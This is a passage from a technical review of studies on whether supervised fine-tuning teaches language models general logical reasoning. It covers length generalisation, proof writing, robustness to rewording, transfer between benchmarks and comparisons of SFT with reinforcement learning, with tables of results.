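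These figures are some evidence against the view that SFT mostly selects existing abilities. Before fine-tuning, and with the same three examples in the prompt, the largest model scored 11.1% and the smallest 1.1%. The view could still hold if the base models could follow the logic but not the requirement to give an exact set of premises. Such a gap is possible. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 88.5% with examples and no fine-tuning, but 85% of its errors were valid proofs with unnecessary premises, so it found a valid proof about 98% of the time. But there is no similar evidence that the smallest Qwen model could already do the logic.

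To test new lengths, Bertolazzi and colleagues left the five longest or the five shortest lengths of each type out of training. For the meta-learning models, they also varied whether the examples in the test prompt had lengths from the training range or the test range.

| Weights | Method | Trained on short, tested on long | Trained on long, tested on short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Ordinary SFT | 63.5% | 56.7% |
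| 1.5 billion | Meta-learning, examples of training lengths | 76.4% | 70.9% |
| 1.5 billion | Meta-learning, examples of test lengths | 91.8% | 71.1% |
| 3 billion | Ordinary SFT | 76.8% | 71.9% |
| 3 billion | Meta-learning, examples of training lengths | 87.6% | 77.2% |
| 3 billion | Meta-learning, examples of test lengths | 95.9% | 78.5% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary SFT | 80.8% | 71.1% |
| 7 billion | Meta-learning, examples of training lengths | 90.0% | 76.2% |
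| 7 billion | Meta-learning, examples of test lengths | 96.8% | 83.4% |

Every model did better on unseen long problems than on unseen short ones. With ordinary SFT, the largest model scored 13 points lower on unseen long problems and 26 points lower on unseen short ones than when it was trained on all lengths, though some of the drop may come from having about a third fewer training examples. Meta-learning improved results on both. With three long examples in the prompt, the largest model did almost as well on long problems as when it had trained on them. Three short examples helped much less on short problems.

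Meta-learning's lead may not come entirely from better abstraction. The three examples also show the model which type of inference to use, and many of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes came from choosing the wrong type. Models given ordinary SFT consistently struggled with type 5, where meta-learning did much better. But a model has to learn to use the examples before they help. When Bertolazzi and colleagues gave them to the largest model after ordinary SFT, its accuracy on familiar lengths fell from 95.8% to 92.9%.

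The advantage for long problems also depends on the amount of training data. With a tenth of the data, the largest model after ordinary SFT scored 43.9% on unpractised long problems and 45.3% on short ones. With the full data, it scored 37 points higher on long problems and 26 points higher on short ones than with a tenth. The meta-learning model trained on little data did better on short problems (69.2%) than on long ones (60.9%). More practice at the same lengths seems to help a model extend a pattern more than shorten one.

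The errors show that the models used length as a cue, since the right answers in training had always contained a certain number of premises. After ordinary SFT on short problems, 90% of the largest model's wrong answers to long problems left out at least one "all" premise, and these answers were missing 6.7 on average. After SFT on long problems, 28% of its wrong answers to short problems were valid but included unneeded premises, 6.2 on average. The meta-learning models made the same two kinds of mistake.

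After ordinary SFT, the largest model handled new names well only when they resembled the old ones. Its accuracy fell by less than a point when other invented words replaced the original ones, but it fell to 57.8% when symbols such as "x2435" replaced them. The meta-learning model still scored 86.9% with the symbols. The logic was the same in all these problems, so a rule that held for any a and b would have worked with the symbols too.

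### Written proofs against direct answers

The Qwen models in these experiments listed their premises without reasoning first. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) examined whether written reasoning helps with longer problems. They built PITA, a collection of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic. This logic joins whole statements with words such as "and", "or" and "implies". For example, "p implies (p or q)" is true whatever p and q are. Each statement in PITA comes with a step-by-step proof search, including dead ends, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

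Some models were fine-tuned to write out the search before answering "true" or "false", and others to answer directly. The training statements had proofs no longer than the median, and the test used statements with longer proofs. Both kinds of model did well on new statements whose proofs were within the training lengths.

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan compared four families of statements that differ in breadth (the number of different statements of a given size) and depth (the number of distinct states that a proof search passes through). Two families are broad, one allowing all the connecting words and the other only "implies". The other two are narrow. One only requires the model to check whether a name occurs in a list joined by "or". The other is the deepest of the four and contains versions of the pigeonhole principle, which states that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two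 pigeons must share a hole. Proofs of these statements can become exponentially long. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 7 billion weights for the pigeonhole family and 32 billion for the others.

| Family | Direct answer | Written proof first | Proof attempts that gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All connecting words (broad) | 78.6% | 88.3% | 2.3% |
| "Implies" only (broad) | 34.8% | 76.4% | 1.9% |
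| Lists joined by "or" (narrow) | 100.0% | 96.6% | 3.0% |
| Pigeonhole (narrow, deepest) | 83.4% | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Written proofs helped on the broad families and hurt on the narrow ones. On pigeonhole statements, direct answers were 47 points more accurate than written proofs in these averages, and Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan report a largest gap of 50 points. A large part of this gap arose because nearly half of the proof attempts reached the length limit without an answer and so counted as wrong. When the model did answer, it was right about 72% of the time, still below the direct model's 83.4%, even though the attempts that finished were probably on easier statements.

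The raw scores can be misleading because the proportion of true statements changes with length. In the pigeonhole test, 86.8% of the statements were false, so a model that always answered "false" would have outscored both models. However, the direct model correctly identified every true statement and 81% of the false ones, so it was not always answering "false".

In the "implies" family, 99% of the training statements were true but only 14% of the test statements were. The direct model got only 27% of the false statements right, so it had evidently learned to favour "true" as a shortcut. The model that wrote proofs got 80% of the false statements right when it gave an answer. Its answer depended on what it had just written, which made the frequency of "true" in training a less useful cue. *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast. Small models trained from scratch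 learned the inference rules for chains of up to five steps when the training data spelled out the steps, but learning them was much harder when the data gave only yes-or-no answers.

A correct answer did not guarantee a correct proof, however. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan used Lean to check 100 outputs per family from models with 7 billion weights. Only 39% of the "implies" statements that the model classified correctly came with a correct written search. On pigeonhole statements, the model claimed in its output to have found a proof 15 times, and none was valid. Yet on average, 82% of the steps in a pigeonhole attempt came before the first invalid one. In one failed attempt on a broad-family statement, the model had derived "True or p" and should have considered the two cases separately. Instead, it applied a rule that works only on a contradiction and then marked the whole statement as proved.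 Peng and colleagues found the same mistake with theorems, which models applied where their conditions did not hold.

To see why depth and breadth might pull in opposite directions, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan also analysed a one-layer network on a much simpler task. The network had to say whether one symbol leads to another, given *B* separate chains of *D* symbols each, after training only on pairs that lie close together. They measured how the largest depth it could learn grows with its width *H*, the number of values it uses to represent each token:

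$$D_{\text{direct}} \propto H \qquad D_{\text{written}} \propto \sqrt{H}$$

Doubling the width doubles the depth that a direct model can learn, but raises it by only about 41% for a model that writes out the chain. As the written chain grows, the relevant symbol becomes a smaller part of what the network averages over. As the breadth *B* increases, however, accuracy on more distant pairs falls in proportion to 1/*B*² for the direct model but does not fall for the model that writes out the chain. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan do not claim that this explains the pigeonhole results, where unfinished proofs matter more.

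### New maps and longer paths

The language models in these studies had seen unknown amounts of logic before fine-tuning. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* by training small transformers from scratch to find shortest paths. They pretrained each network on random walks over several grid maps with some connections blocked. The network learned the layouts but could not produce shortest paths. They then fine-tuned it on shortest paths of up to 20 moves on one of the maps. It had to write the moves (north, south, east or west) from a given start to a given end without any reasoning first.

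The fine-tuned network found shortest paths on the other maps more than 90% of the time. Those maps shared no locations with the training map, so memorised routes could not have helped. This is strong evidence that SFT taught the network a general procedure. Tong, Ye and colleagues also trained a small readout network to estimate the remaining distance to the goal from the fine-tuned network's internal activity. On a new map, with distances divided into ten bands, the readout identified the correct band up to 86% of the time. The fine-tuned network may move to whichever neighbouring location is closer to the goal, but the readout shows only that the distance information is present, not that the network uses it.

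Transfer to new maps depended on which examples the training set contained. With the number of training examples fixed at one fairly small value, training on many different start and end points with one path each gave 94% accuracy, while fewer pairs with 32 paths each gave 82%. The share of the map's locations that appeared in training also mattered. Pairing each start with 128 destinations instead of one raised accuracy from 8% to 29% when 4% of locations appeared, and from 47% to 91% when 32% did. An experiment with Qwen2.5 7B and about 1,000 mathematics problems on gains and losses gave a similar result. Accuracy was 70% before fine-tuning, 72% after training on ten solutions per problem, and 82% after training on problems chosen to cover as many combinations of operations as possible.

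Longer paths were a different matter. The network solved 77.4% of paths with 21 to 30 moves and 53.0% of those with 31 to 40. The decline could simply mean that a longer path has more places to go wrong. To check this, Tong, Ye and colleagues split each path into two halves, each within the trained length, and gave them to the network as separate problems. If *W* means that it solves the whole path and *H* that it solves both halves, then

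$$\Pr(W) = \Pr(W \mid H)\,\Pr(H) + \Pr(W \text{ and not } H)$$

| Moves | Both halves solved | Whole path solved, given both halves | Whole path solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 to 30 | 84.6% | 81.1% | 77.4% |
| 31 to 40 | 79.6% | 58.9% | 53.0% |

The network solved both halves almost as often for the longer paths as for the shorter ones. But even when it could solve both halves of a path with 31 to 40 moves, it failed on the whole path 41% of the time. Most of the decline therefore occurs because the network fails to join parts it can solve separately.

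The model still mostly followed the map, since only 6% of its errors on paths of 41 to 50 moves involved an impossible move. In 45% it reached the goal by a longer route, and in 49% it never reached the goal. Adding paths of 32 or 34 moves, about 1% of the training data, raised accuracy on 30-move paths to nearly 90%. Paths of 22 or 24 moves helped little even when there were far more of them, and paths of 80 moves made performance worse. So few examples would be very unlikely to teach the model a general procedure from scratch, so they probably adjusted something it had already learned. But a fully abstract rule would not have needed this adjustment, because the definition of a shortest path does not change at 20 moves.

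Reinforcement learning (RL) did not remove the limit. Tong, Ye and colleagues continued training with RL from various stages of SFT, rewarding only correct shortest paths. RL was more stable than SFT, which eventually overfitted after many passes over the same data. But RL never beat the best SFT network on new maps or longer paths, and it made nearly the same kinds of errors. Sampling ten paths and keeping the shortest improved both, but accuracy still fell as paths got longer.

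The ceiling may be specific to this setting. RL used the same short paths as SFT, so the network was never rewarded for solving a long one, and it could not reason before answering. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RL on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers solved nearly 70% of five-number puzzles and about 40% of six-number ones in at least one of 32 attempts. Models in that study also produced a family of solution patterns absent from training, such as dividing one number by another and adding a third. Succeeding at least once in 32 attempts is much easier than succeeding in a single attempt, but these models clearly outperformed the base model on puzzle lengths absent from training.

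### A missing rule or faulty execution

Even a model that has fully learned a rule can fail on long problems if it sometimes makes a mistake applying it. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a model completes 10 steps without error about 90% of the time and 100 steps about 37% of the time. A steep drop in accuracy on longer problems therefore doesn't prove that the model failed to learn the rule.

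*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that most failures on lengthened versions of simple tasks are of this kind. In its experiments, models received the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. Larger models completed many more steps than small ones, even when the small ones were almost perfect on a single step. But accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, which the formula does not allow for. This was partly because models made more mistakes when the text already contained mistakes they had made, a situation SFT gives them no practice in. Earlier mistakes had less effect when models reasoned before each answer.

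Faulty execution explains some of the length failures better than others. GPT-4o-mini's errors on long syllogisms look like slips, since training at those lengths did not prevent them. The pigeonhole attempts mostly consist of valid steps that make no progress or never end. Faulty execution explains the path network's failures less well, because it failed on whole paths far more often than its success on the halves would predict. Faulty execution cannot explain why models trained on long syllogisms failed on short ones. The models had learned something more general than their examples, since they handled entirely new lists of premises, but it remained tied to the lengths and answer patterns in their training.

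An error that looks like a slip can also come from a shortcut the model learned. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model trained on written reasoning can fit its examples by relying on text outside the subtask it is working on. This shortcut fails when the surrounding text no longer resembles the training data. The model could learn the correct rule, but it learns the shortcut because the shortcut is simpler. Solving each subtask in a separate context prevents this, because the model cannot see the rest of the text. The same idea may explain why single proof steps transferred so well when Enström and colleagues used a program to keep track of the facts.

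Much stronger models still have trouble with long proofs. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested frontier reasoning models on 2,400 logic programs whose proofs form a simple chain of up to 22 steps. Each step needs only a substitution and a fact from the program, but the models struggled to continue the chain as it got longer. The programs also grew, to a median of 62,000 tokens, so the models had to find each fact among many more irrelevant ones. Testing a model on the same 22-step chain without the irrelevant facts, and then on each step separately, would show whether it fails at making the inferences, finding the facts, or connecting the steps.

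## Whether answers survive a change of wording or logical form

Researchers can also make a familiar inference new to a model by stating the rules in a different logical form while keeping the facts and the question the same. A model that has learned the rule behind the inference should give the same answer to both versions. Fine-tuned models often change their answers, but showing that fine-tuning causes this is harder.

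### One rule in three forms

Consider the rule "If the alarm rings, the door locks". It is false in only one case, when the alarm rings and the door does not lock. Two other sentences are false in exactly that case, so they are logically equivalent to the rule. With *p* for "the alarm rings" and *q* for "the door locks":

$$(p \rightarrow q) \iff (\neg q \rightarrow \neg p) \iff (\neg p \lor q)$$

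| Form | Rule | Equivalent to the first? |
|---|---|---|
| Implication | If the alarm rings, the door locks. | Yes |
| Contrapositive | If the door does not lock, the alarm does not ring. | Yes |
| Disjunction | The alarm does not ring, or the door locks. | Yes |
| Converse | If the door locks, the alarm rings. | No |

Suppose the alarm is ringing. With the implication, a model can find this fact after "if" and copy the rest of the sentence as its answer. This shortcut fails with the contrapositive, because the clause after "if" is about the door and the clause about the alarm comes last. The disjunction keeps the clauses in order but has no "if", so a model that relies on that word will find no rule to apply. Both forms also add "not", which misleads a model that has learned to associate "not" with the answer "false".

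The converse has almost the same words as the implication, but it doesn't imply that the door locks when the alarm rings. A model that follows the logic has to treat the converse differently from the other three.

### Training on implications only

In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B on 1,500 problems with written-out reasoning, in which every rule was an implication. They then made 900 new problems of the same kind and restated the rules in four ways without changing the facts or questions: with disjunctions, with double negations, with De Morgan's laws (which turn "A or B" into "not both not-A and not-B"), and with a mix of these forms. The models had to answer "true", "false" or "uncertain", so guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

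They compared ordinary SFT with their own method, LoGIST, which adds a logic encoder to the model:

| Model and method | Implications | Disjunctions | Double negations | De Morgan | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | 68.3% | 58.8% | 62.5% | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| Llama, SFT with encoder | 69.3% | 60.4% | 65.0% | 64.7% | 65.1% |
| Qwen, SFT | 66.2% | 57.9% | 61.0% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen, SFT with encoder | 67.4% | 60.7% | 63.8% | 61.6% | 63.0% |

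After ordinary SFT, Llama scored 5 to 10 points lower on the restated problems than on the implications, and Qwen 5 to 8 points lower. Llama's answers to the two versions of a problem also differed in 18% to 26% of cases, depending on the form.

The encoder uses a decision diagram of each problem, which treats every basic statement as a yes-or-no variable and checks the variables one at a time until the result is determined. If the order of the variables is fixed, equivalent sets of rules produce the same diagram. A small network converts the diagram into a list of numbers that the language model can use through extra layers. The network is trained to produce similar lists for diagrams with the same structure.

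The encoder raised accuracy on the restated problems by 1.5 to 2.8 points. It also helped a little on the implications, so the average gap between the two shrank only from 6.3 to 5.5 points for Llama and from 6.4 to 5.1 for Qwen. The effect on consistency was larger, and Llama's rate of changed answers fell to between 13% and 20%. When Liu and colleagues instead fine-tuned Llama with the diagram written out in the prompt, accuracy hardly changed and answers to the mixed version became less consistent. The encoder's gains therefore depend on how the model receives the diagram, not just on the information in it.

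In these tests the encoder received the correct formal version of each problem, so the model did not have to recognise that two sentences mean the same thing. Correct translations were not essential, however. In an experiment with reinforcement learning, Llama translated the problems into logic itself, often imperfectly, and accuracy on the mixed version was 65.6%, compared with 66.8% with the correct translation and 62.7% without the encoder.

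The drop after ordinary SFT is real, but there are two reasons not to attribute it to SFT. Liu and colleagues give no scores for the two models before fine-tuning, so the models may already have had the same weakness. Llama also changed its answers more often than after SFT, in 30% to 38% of cases, when it was trained on the same implications with two reinforcement learning methods. Both models also got about a third of the implications wrong, so they had not mastered even the form they were trained on.

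Some of the trouble with disjunctions may come from ambiguous English. One printed rule has the form "it is not the case that A or B, or C", which is meant to say that either C holds or neither A nor B does. A reader could also take the negation to cover all three, so that the rule denies C. A model that read the rule this way would get the wrong answer even if it reasoned correctly.

### Edits and disguises

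Two other studies tested a wider range of models and changes. All the models had completed their developers' full training, and neither study compares a model with an earlier version of itself. The results therefore show how stable the finished models' answers are, but cannot separate the effect of SFT from the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) edited problems from three logic benchmarks. They took a symbolic version of each problem and changed one operator, for example "or" to "and", or "right of" to "left of". A solver then checked whether the answer had changed. If it hadn't, Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the sentence to match the new operator, and the procedure moved on to the next sentence. These edits change a problem's meaning but keep its answer, so a model that follows the logic should reach the same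 answer by a somewhat different route.

Average accuracy barely changed. Gemma 3 27B scored 81.2% on FOLIO, a benchmark written by experts, and 82.1% after either one or two edits. But after one edit, its results changed on 16.2% of the problems that could be edited, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. After two edits, 26.9% changed, though that is only 7 of 26 problems. On puzzles about the order of objects, only 2% to 4% of Qwen3 4B's results changed.

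Thatikonda and colleagues also made single edits that changed the correct answer. On FOLIO, these edits lowered the accuracy of six of the seven models by 16 to 29 points, while single edits that kept the answer changed accuracy by less than 6 points in either direction. The models gave the old answer to 16% to 42% of the altered problems. They may have memorised answers to a public benchmark, or recognised the type of problem and answered without taking the edit into account. Some of these matches are due to chance, because FOLIO has three possible answers and a random wrong one would match the old answer half the time.

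*Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports bigger drops. They disguised 1,108 questions on first-order logic, family relations, number series and directions. On first-order logic, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98% to 56%, o4-mini's from 92% to 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 82% to 69%. Two undergraduates averaged up to 99% on both the plain and the disguised questions.

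Besides restating the logic, many of the disguised puzzles add steps or require the model to decode something before it can start reasoning. In the family puzzles, "A is the brother of B" can become a chain through a great-grandfather, a grandson and a sister-in-law. The direction puzzles gain detours that cancel out, and the number series replace digits with planet names or 32-character codes.

Even the first-order logic questions do not isolate the effect of logical form. In one printed example, Borah and colleagues replace "Humans are mammals" with a negated implication. The new sentence still means that all humans are mammals, but it adds the claim that something is not an animal. The size of the effect also depends on the prompt. GPT-5's score drops by 42 points, but by only 21 when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, mostly because its score on the plain questions is lower with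 that prompt.

### Whether the new version is simply harder

Double negations are harder to process than plain statements, for both people and models. A model could therefore score lower on restated problems because they are longer or harder, rather than because it depends on the wording in its training data.

Liu and colleagues tried to rule out difficulty as the cause by comparing restated versions of the problems with each other. Qwen3-Next-80B, a finished model, gave different answers to the mixed and disjunctive versions of 19.2% of problems. Repeating the original problems changed only 2.6% of its answers. With OpenAI's o3, 12.5% of problems went from right to wrong between these two versions, and 10.8% from wrong to right. Liu and colleagues argue that changes from right to wrong should dominate if difficulty were the cause.

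The argument does not quite work. Two equally hard versions would produce changes in both directions even if the model had no trouble with equivalence as such. If a model solves each version with probability *a*, and its errors on them are independent, it gets exactly one of the two right with probability

$$2a(1-a)$$

At *a* = 0.7 that is 42%, split evenly between the two directions. The 2.6% figure doesn't help either, because it comes from the original problems, and a model may well be less consistent on harder ones.

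Jiang and Zhai (2026) control for length much better in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They described a queue of people in sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked who was first and last. The equivalent sentence "Bob is behind Amy" is shorter, contains no negation and adds no step. Reordering the sentences changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting all of them with "behind" lowered accuracy by another 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5, which did little reasoning in this test. Longer text cannot explain that drop, although the model does have to convert "behind" into the "in front of" used in the question.

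A model can handle a change in grammar and still fail when the logical form changes. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, used the passive voice as a control because it changes the grammar but not the logic. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini answered both the original and the reworded version correctly in 98.7% of cases for the passive and 72.4% for the contrapositive. But their contrapositives are also harder to apply. In the printed example, the fact "It is raining" no longer matches the rule's condition, so the model has to work backwards.

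*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) separates the effect of extra logical words from the effect of extra logic. The study padded simple implications with phrases such as "and True" and "or False", which don't change the inference, and models needed only a little more training. At a depth of 24, rules with real conjunctions took about 3.8 times as much training as the padded ones. Logical words alone therefore don't add much difficulty, at least in training.

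These controls show that length and unfamiliar vocabulary cannot fully explain the difference, but some equivalent forms may still require a harder inference. Reasoning before answering removes much of the difference, as one would expect if difficulty played a part. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on contrapositives rose from 72.4% to 94.5%. GPT-5.4 at high effort answered 99.4% of Jiang and Zhai's rewritten problems correctly for queues of up to 1,024 people, but its accuracy fell to 65.0% in a separate test with 2,048.

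The evidence on SFT itself is mixed. Jiang and Zhai fine-tuned a model on their ordering problems and found little transfer to held-out problems, while reinforcement learning transferred better. In *Represented but misread* (2026), two base models called almost every negated statement false, although probes could recover the right answer from their internal activity. After SFT, both models answered correctly. This result fits the view that fine-tuning selects abilities a model already has.

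A crossed experiment would separate the effect of a logical form's difficulty from the effect of training on that form. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of a base model on implications and another on disjunctions with the same facts, then test both copies on both forms. If disjunctions are simply harder, both copies should do worse on them. If performance depends on the form used in training, each copy should do better on the form it was trained on.

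### Letters or everyday content

If SFT teaches logic, it should matter little whether the training problems are about everyday things or meaningless strings of letters. In an early test of this, *Disentangling Logic*, Hua, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built 256 logical templates at four levels of difficulty. In the abstract version of one template, the rule is "(vxkgr or caunc) → ybyz", and the model has to work out the truth value of "caunc" when "ybyz" is false. In an everyday version, the rule is that uplift or erosion produces steep mountains, and the model has to work out what follows about erosion if there are no steep mountains.

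Hua and colleagues fine-tuned three Qwen1.5 models and GPT-3.5 on 1,280 problems written either with letters or with everyday content. Models trained on letters did well with letters but struggled with everyday content, increasingly so at higher difficulty levels. Models trained on everyday content improved on both. GPT-3.5 did about as well after training on a single subject as on a mixture, so the variety of subjects does not explain the improvement. In finished models, they also found no consistent relation between the length of a problem and accuracy.

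The same 256 templates appear in training and testing, and all versions of a template have the same answer. This overlap makes the failure of abstract training more striking, because the models had seen the same logic and answers but could not use them once words replaced the letters. Models trained on everyday problems could have succeeded by recognising a template and recalling its answer, which makes their success less impressive. At the hardest level, everyday training lost its advantage, and the largest Qwen model did slightly better on everyday problems after abstract training.

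### Proofs in words or symbols

The form of the written reasoning can matter as much as the form of the problem. In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 12,700 problems from two artificial benchmarks, FLD and ProntoQA, with solutions written in ordinary language or in one of three symbolic styles. Solutions in the structured style begin with definitions of the symbols and a translation of the facts, followed by reasoning in formulas. The filtered style is the same but includes only the facts the proof needs, and the direct style omits the definitions.

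Their evaluation framework, FineLogic, also examines the proofs. A second model judged whether every step was valid and whether each step applied just one rule. FOLIO and Multi-LogiEval, the two benchmarks in the first columns below, played no part in training. The results are for Llama:

| Training solutions | FOLIO | Multi-LogiEval | Every step valid | One rule per step throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
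| None | 54.7% | 40.5% | not measured | not measured |
| None, with examples in the prompt | 46.5% | 59.4% | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary language | 57.1% | 71.3% | 40.9% | 13.0% |
| Symbolic, structured | 56.2% | 59.7% | 35.0% | 24.7% |
| Symbolic, filtered | 54.7% | 50.8% | 21.8% | 12.4% |
| Symbolic, direct | 48.3% | 53.9% | 33.7% | 25.1% |

Training on ordinary language transferred best. Models trained on symbols had to translate each new problem before they could reason about it, so their lower scores may come from translation mistakes. But two of the symbolic styles produced about twice as many solutions that kept to one rule per step.

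The rise in fully valid proofs from 4.5% to 40.9% is hard to attribute to a few cues that predict the answer, because a proof counts only if all its steps are sound. But even after the best training, more than half of the proofs contained an invalid step. The gain on FOLIO is about five of its 203 problems. On Multi-LogiEval, putting examples in the prompt, without any training, produced more than half of Llama's gain and nearly all of Qwen's. Qwen scored 37.0% before training, 61.3% with examples and 64.3% after SFT. Zhou and colleagues conclude that SFT induces genuine logical reasoning, but much of Qwen's improvement seems to come from drawing out an ability it already had.

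### From one logic benchmark to another

Logic benchmarks differ in vocabulary, sentence patterns and rules, so training on one and testing on the rest is a rough test of transfer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Phase Transitions*, did this with Qwen2.5 7B and four benchmarks. They also tried a staged curriculum on their own data set, NSA-LR. All models reasoned step by step before answering.

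| Fine-tuned on | ProntoQA | ProofWriter | FOLIO | ProverQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.6% | 55.2% | 66.2% | 60.7% |
| ProntoQA | 69.4% | 54.3% | 65.7% | 55.7% |
| ProofWriter | 70.6% | 54.0% | 63.2% | 60.8% |
| FOLIO | 71.4% | 56.3% | 63.7% | 60.7% |
| ProverQA | 71.2% | 53.5% | 66.7% | 61.5% |
| NSA-LR, staged | 72.0% | 60.7% | 65.2% | 64.2% |

The first four fine-tuned models hardly learned the benchmarks they were trained on, so their results cannot show whether rules or cues transfer, though Zhang and colleagues take them as evidence that training on a single benchmark fails to generalise. Accuracy on the benchmark used for training fell by a quarter of a point on average, and accuracy on the other three rose by a tenth of a point. The model trained on ProntoQA did worse on it than the three models trained on other benchmarks. The training made a single pass and updated only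 a small set of added weights, whereas Zhou and colleagues updated all the weights over three passes.

The staged curriculum begins with two models, one fine-tuned on problems in ordinary language and the other on the same problems in logical notation. It then blends their weights:

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{language}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{notation}}$$

The blended model trains further on both kinds of data. It then trains on problems in order of increasing complexity, a score based on the number of logical operators and steps, with easier problems kept in the mix as harder ones are added. The final model improved on three of the four outside benchmarks, by 3.5 to 5.6 points, but dropped one point on FOLIO.

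The staged model differs from the others in several ways, including its data, notation and amount of training, so the table cannot show which of them helped. In the more informative tests on NSA-LR itself, the blended model scored 60.6% before the curriculum and 65.0% after it. Training from easy to hard without keeping the easier problems lowered its score to 56.6%, because the model forgot what it had learned earlier. Accuracy was highest with λ at about 0.3, and training on notation alone made the model clearly worse than no training, in line with what Zhou and colleagues found for symbolic proofs.

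Even the staged model's accuracy dropped sharply at the same level of problem complexity as the untuned model's, although fine-tuning raised scores both below and above that level. If the model had learned to apply each rule more reliably, it should have handled somewhat more complex problems before its accuracy dropped.

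## Whether the training objective or the data is to blame

A fine-tuned model may rely on a shortcut because of the SFT loss or because of the training examples. With Theorem-SFT, Peng and colleagues kept the loss and improved results by changing the examples. The reverse test keeps the problems and replaces SFT with reinforcement learning (RL). SFT's reputation for memorising comes from such comparisons, and researchers in several later studies have responded by improving the examples.

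### A rule that changes at test time

The slogan that SFT memorises while RL generalises comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues' *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). They trained Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, which reads text and images, on two tasks. In GeneralPoints, a card game, the model must write an equation that uses each of four cards once and equals 24. In V-IRL, it follows walking directions through real city streets. Each task has a text version and an image version.

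Chu and colleagues stated a rule in the prompt for both tasks and changed that rule for the test. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. For navigation, the model learned to answer with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to answer with turns such as "slightly left". The test prompt stated the new rule, so the model did not have to guess it.

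Chu and colleagues first trained the model with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows the share of card problems solved and the share of navigation steps that were correct, both under the changed rule.

| Task | Starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
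| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The damage from SFT is much clearer than the benefit of RL. After RL, the model still failed on about 85% of the card problems with the new values. The gain also depended on a checking program that gave feedback on each attempt before the model tried again. With the same amount of computation, RL improved performance on the text card game under the new rule by 0.48 points with one round of checking and by 5.99 points with ten.

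SFT also did worse than RL when the rule stayed the same and only the images changed. After training on black suits, the model's score on red suits fell from 23.6% to 13.7% with SFT and rose to 41.2% with RL. After training on routes in New York, its success rate on routes in other cities fell from 16.7% to 11.1% with SFT and rose to 77.8% with RL.

However, every RL run on the card game failed without initial SFT, because the base model wrote long, rambling answers that the program could not score. RL also could not restore performance under the new rule when it started from a model overtrained with SFT. The experiment therefore compares further SFT with RL, each following a moderate amount of SFT.

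### From mathematics to other tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 open reasoning models and found that gains in mathematics carried over to other tasks more consistently in models trained with RL. Because these models differ in many ways, Huan and colleagues also trained two copies of the 14B Qwen3 base model on the same mathematics questions. They trained one with SFT on correct solutions by Qwen3-32B and the other with RL, using GRPO and a reward for correct final answers.

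| Test | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning, average of four tests | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| of which code (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Tasks with little reasoning, average of four tests | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |
| of which following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| of which spotting made-up answers (HaluEval) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

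Huan and colleagues print 60.0% as RL's average for other reasoning, but the four scores they list average 51.0%.

SFT transferred fairly well to other reasoning tasks, apart from code. The large gap is in tasks that need little reasoning, and part of it probably comes from the answer format. HaluEval's questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would score about 50%. The SFT model scored 2.3%, so it probably seldom gave an answer the scoring program could read.

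The SFT model had also learned to deliberate over tasks that needed little deliberation. Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email to a boss, then checked how highly the base model would have ranked each token of the answers. In the SFT model's answer, 158 tokens had changed rank, including repeated uses of "wait", compared with only 14 in the RL model's answer.

In the very similar experiment by Ren and colleagues, SFT outperformed GRPO in mathematics, code and science, while instruction following dipped and recovered only late in training. Huan and colleagues may have tested their SFT model during such a dip.

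### A prompt that never changes

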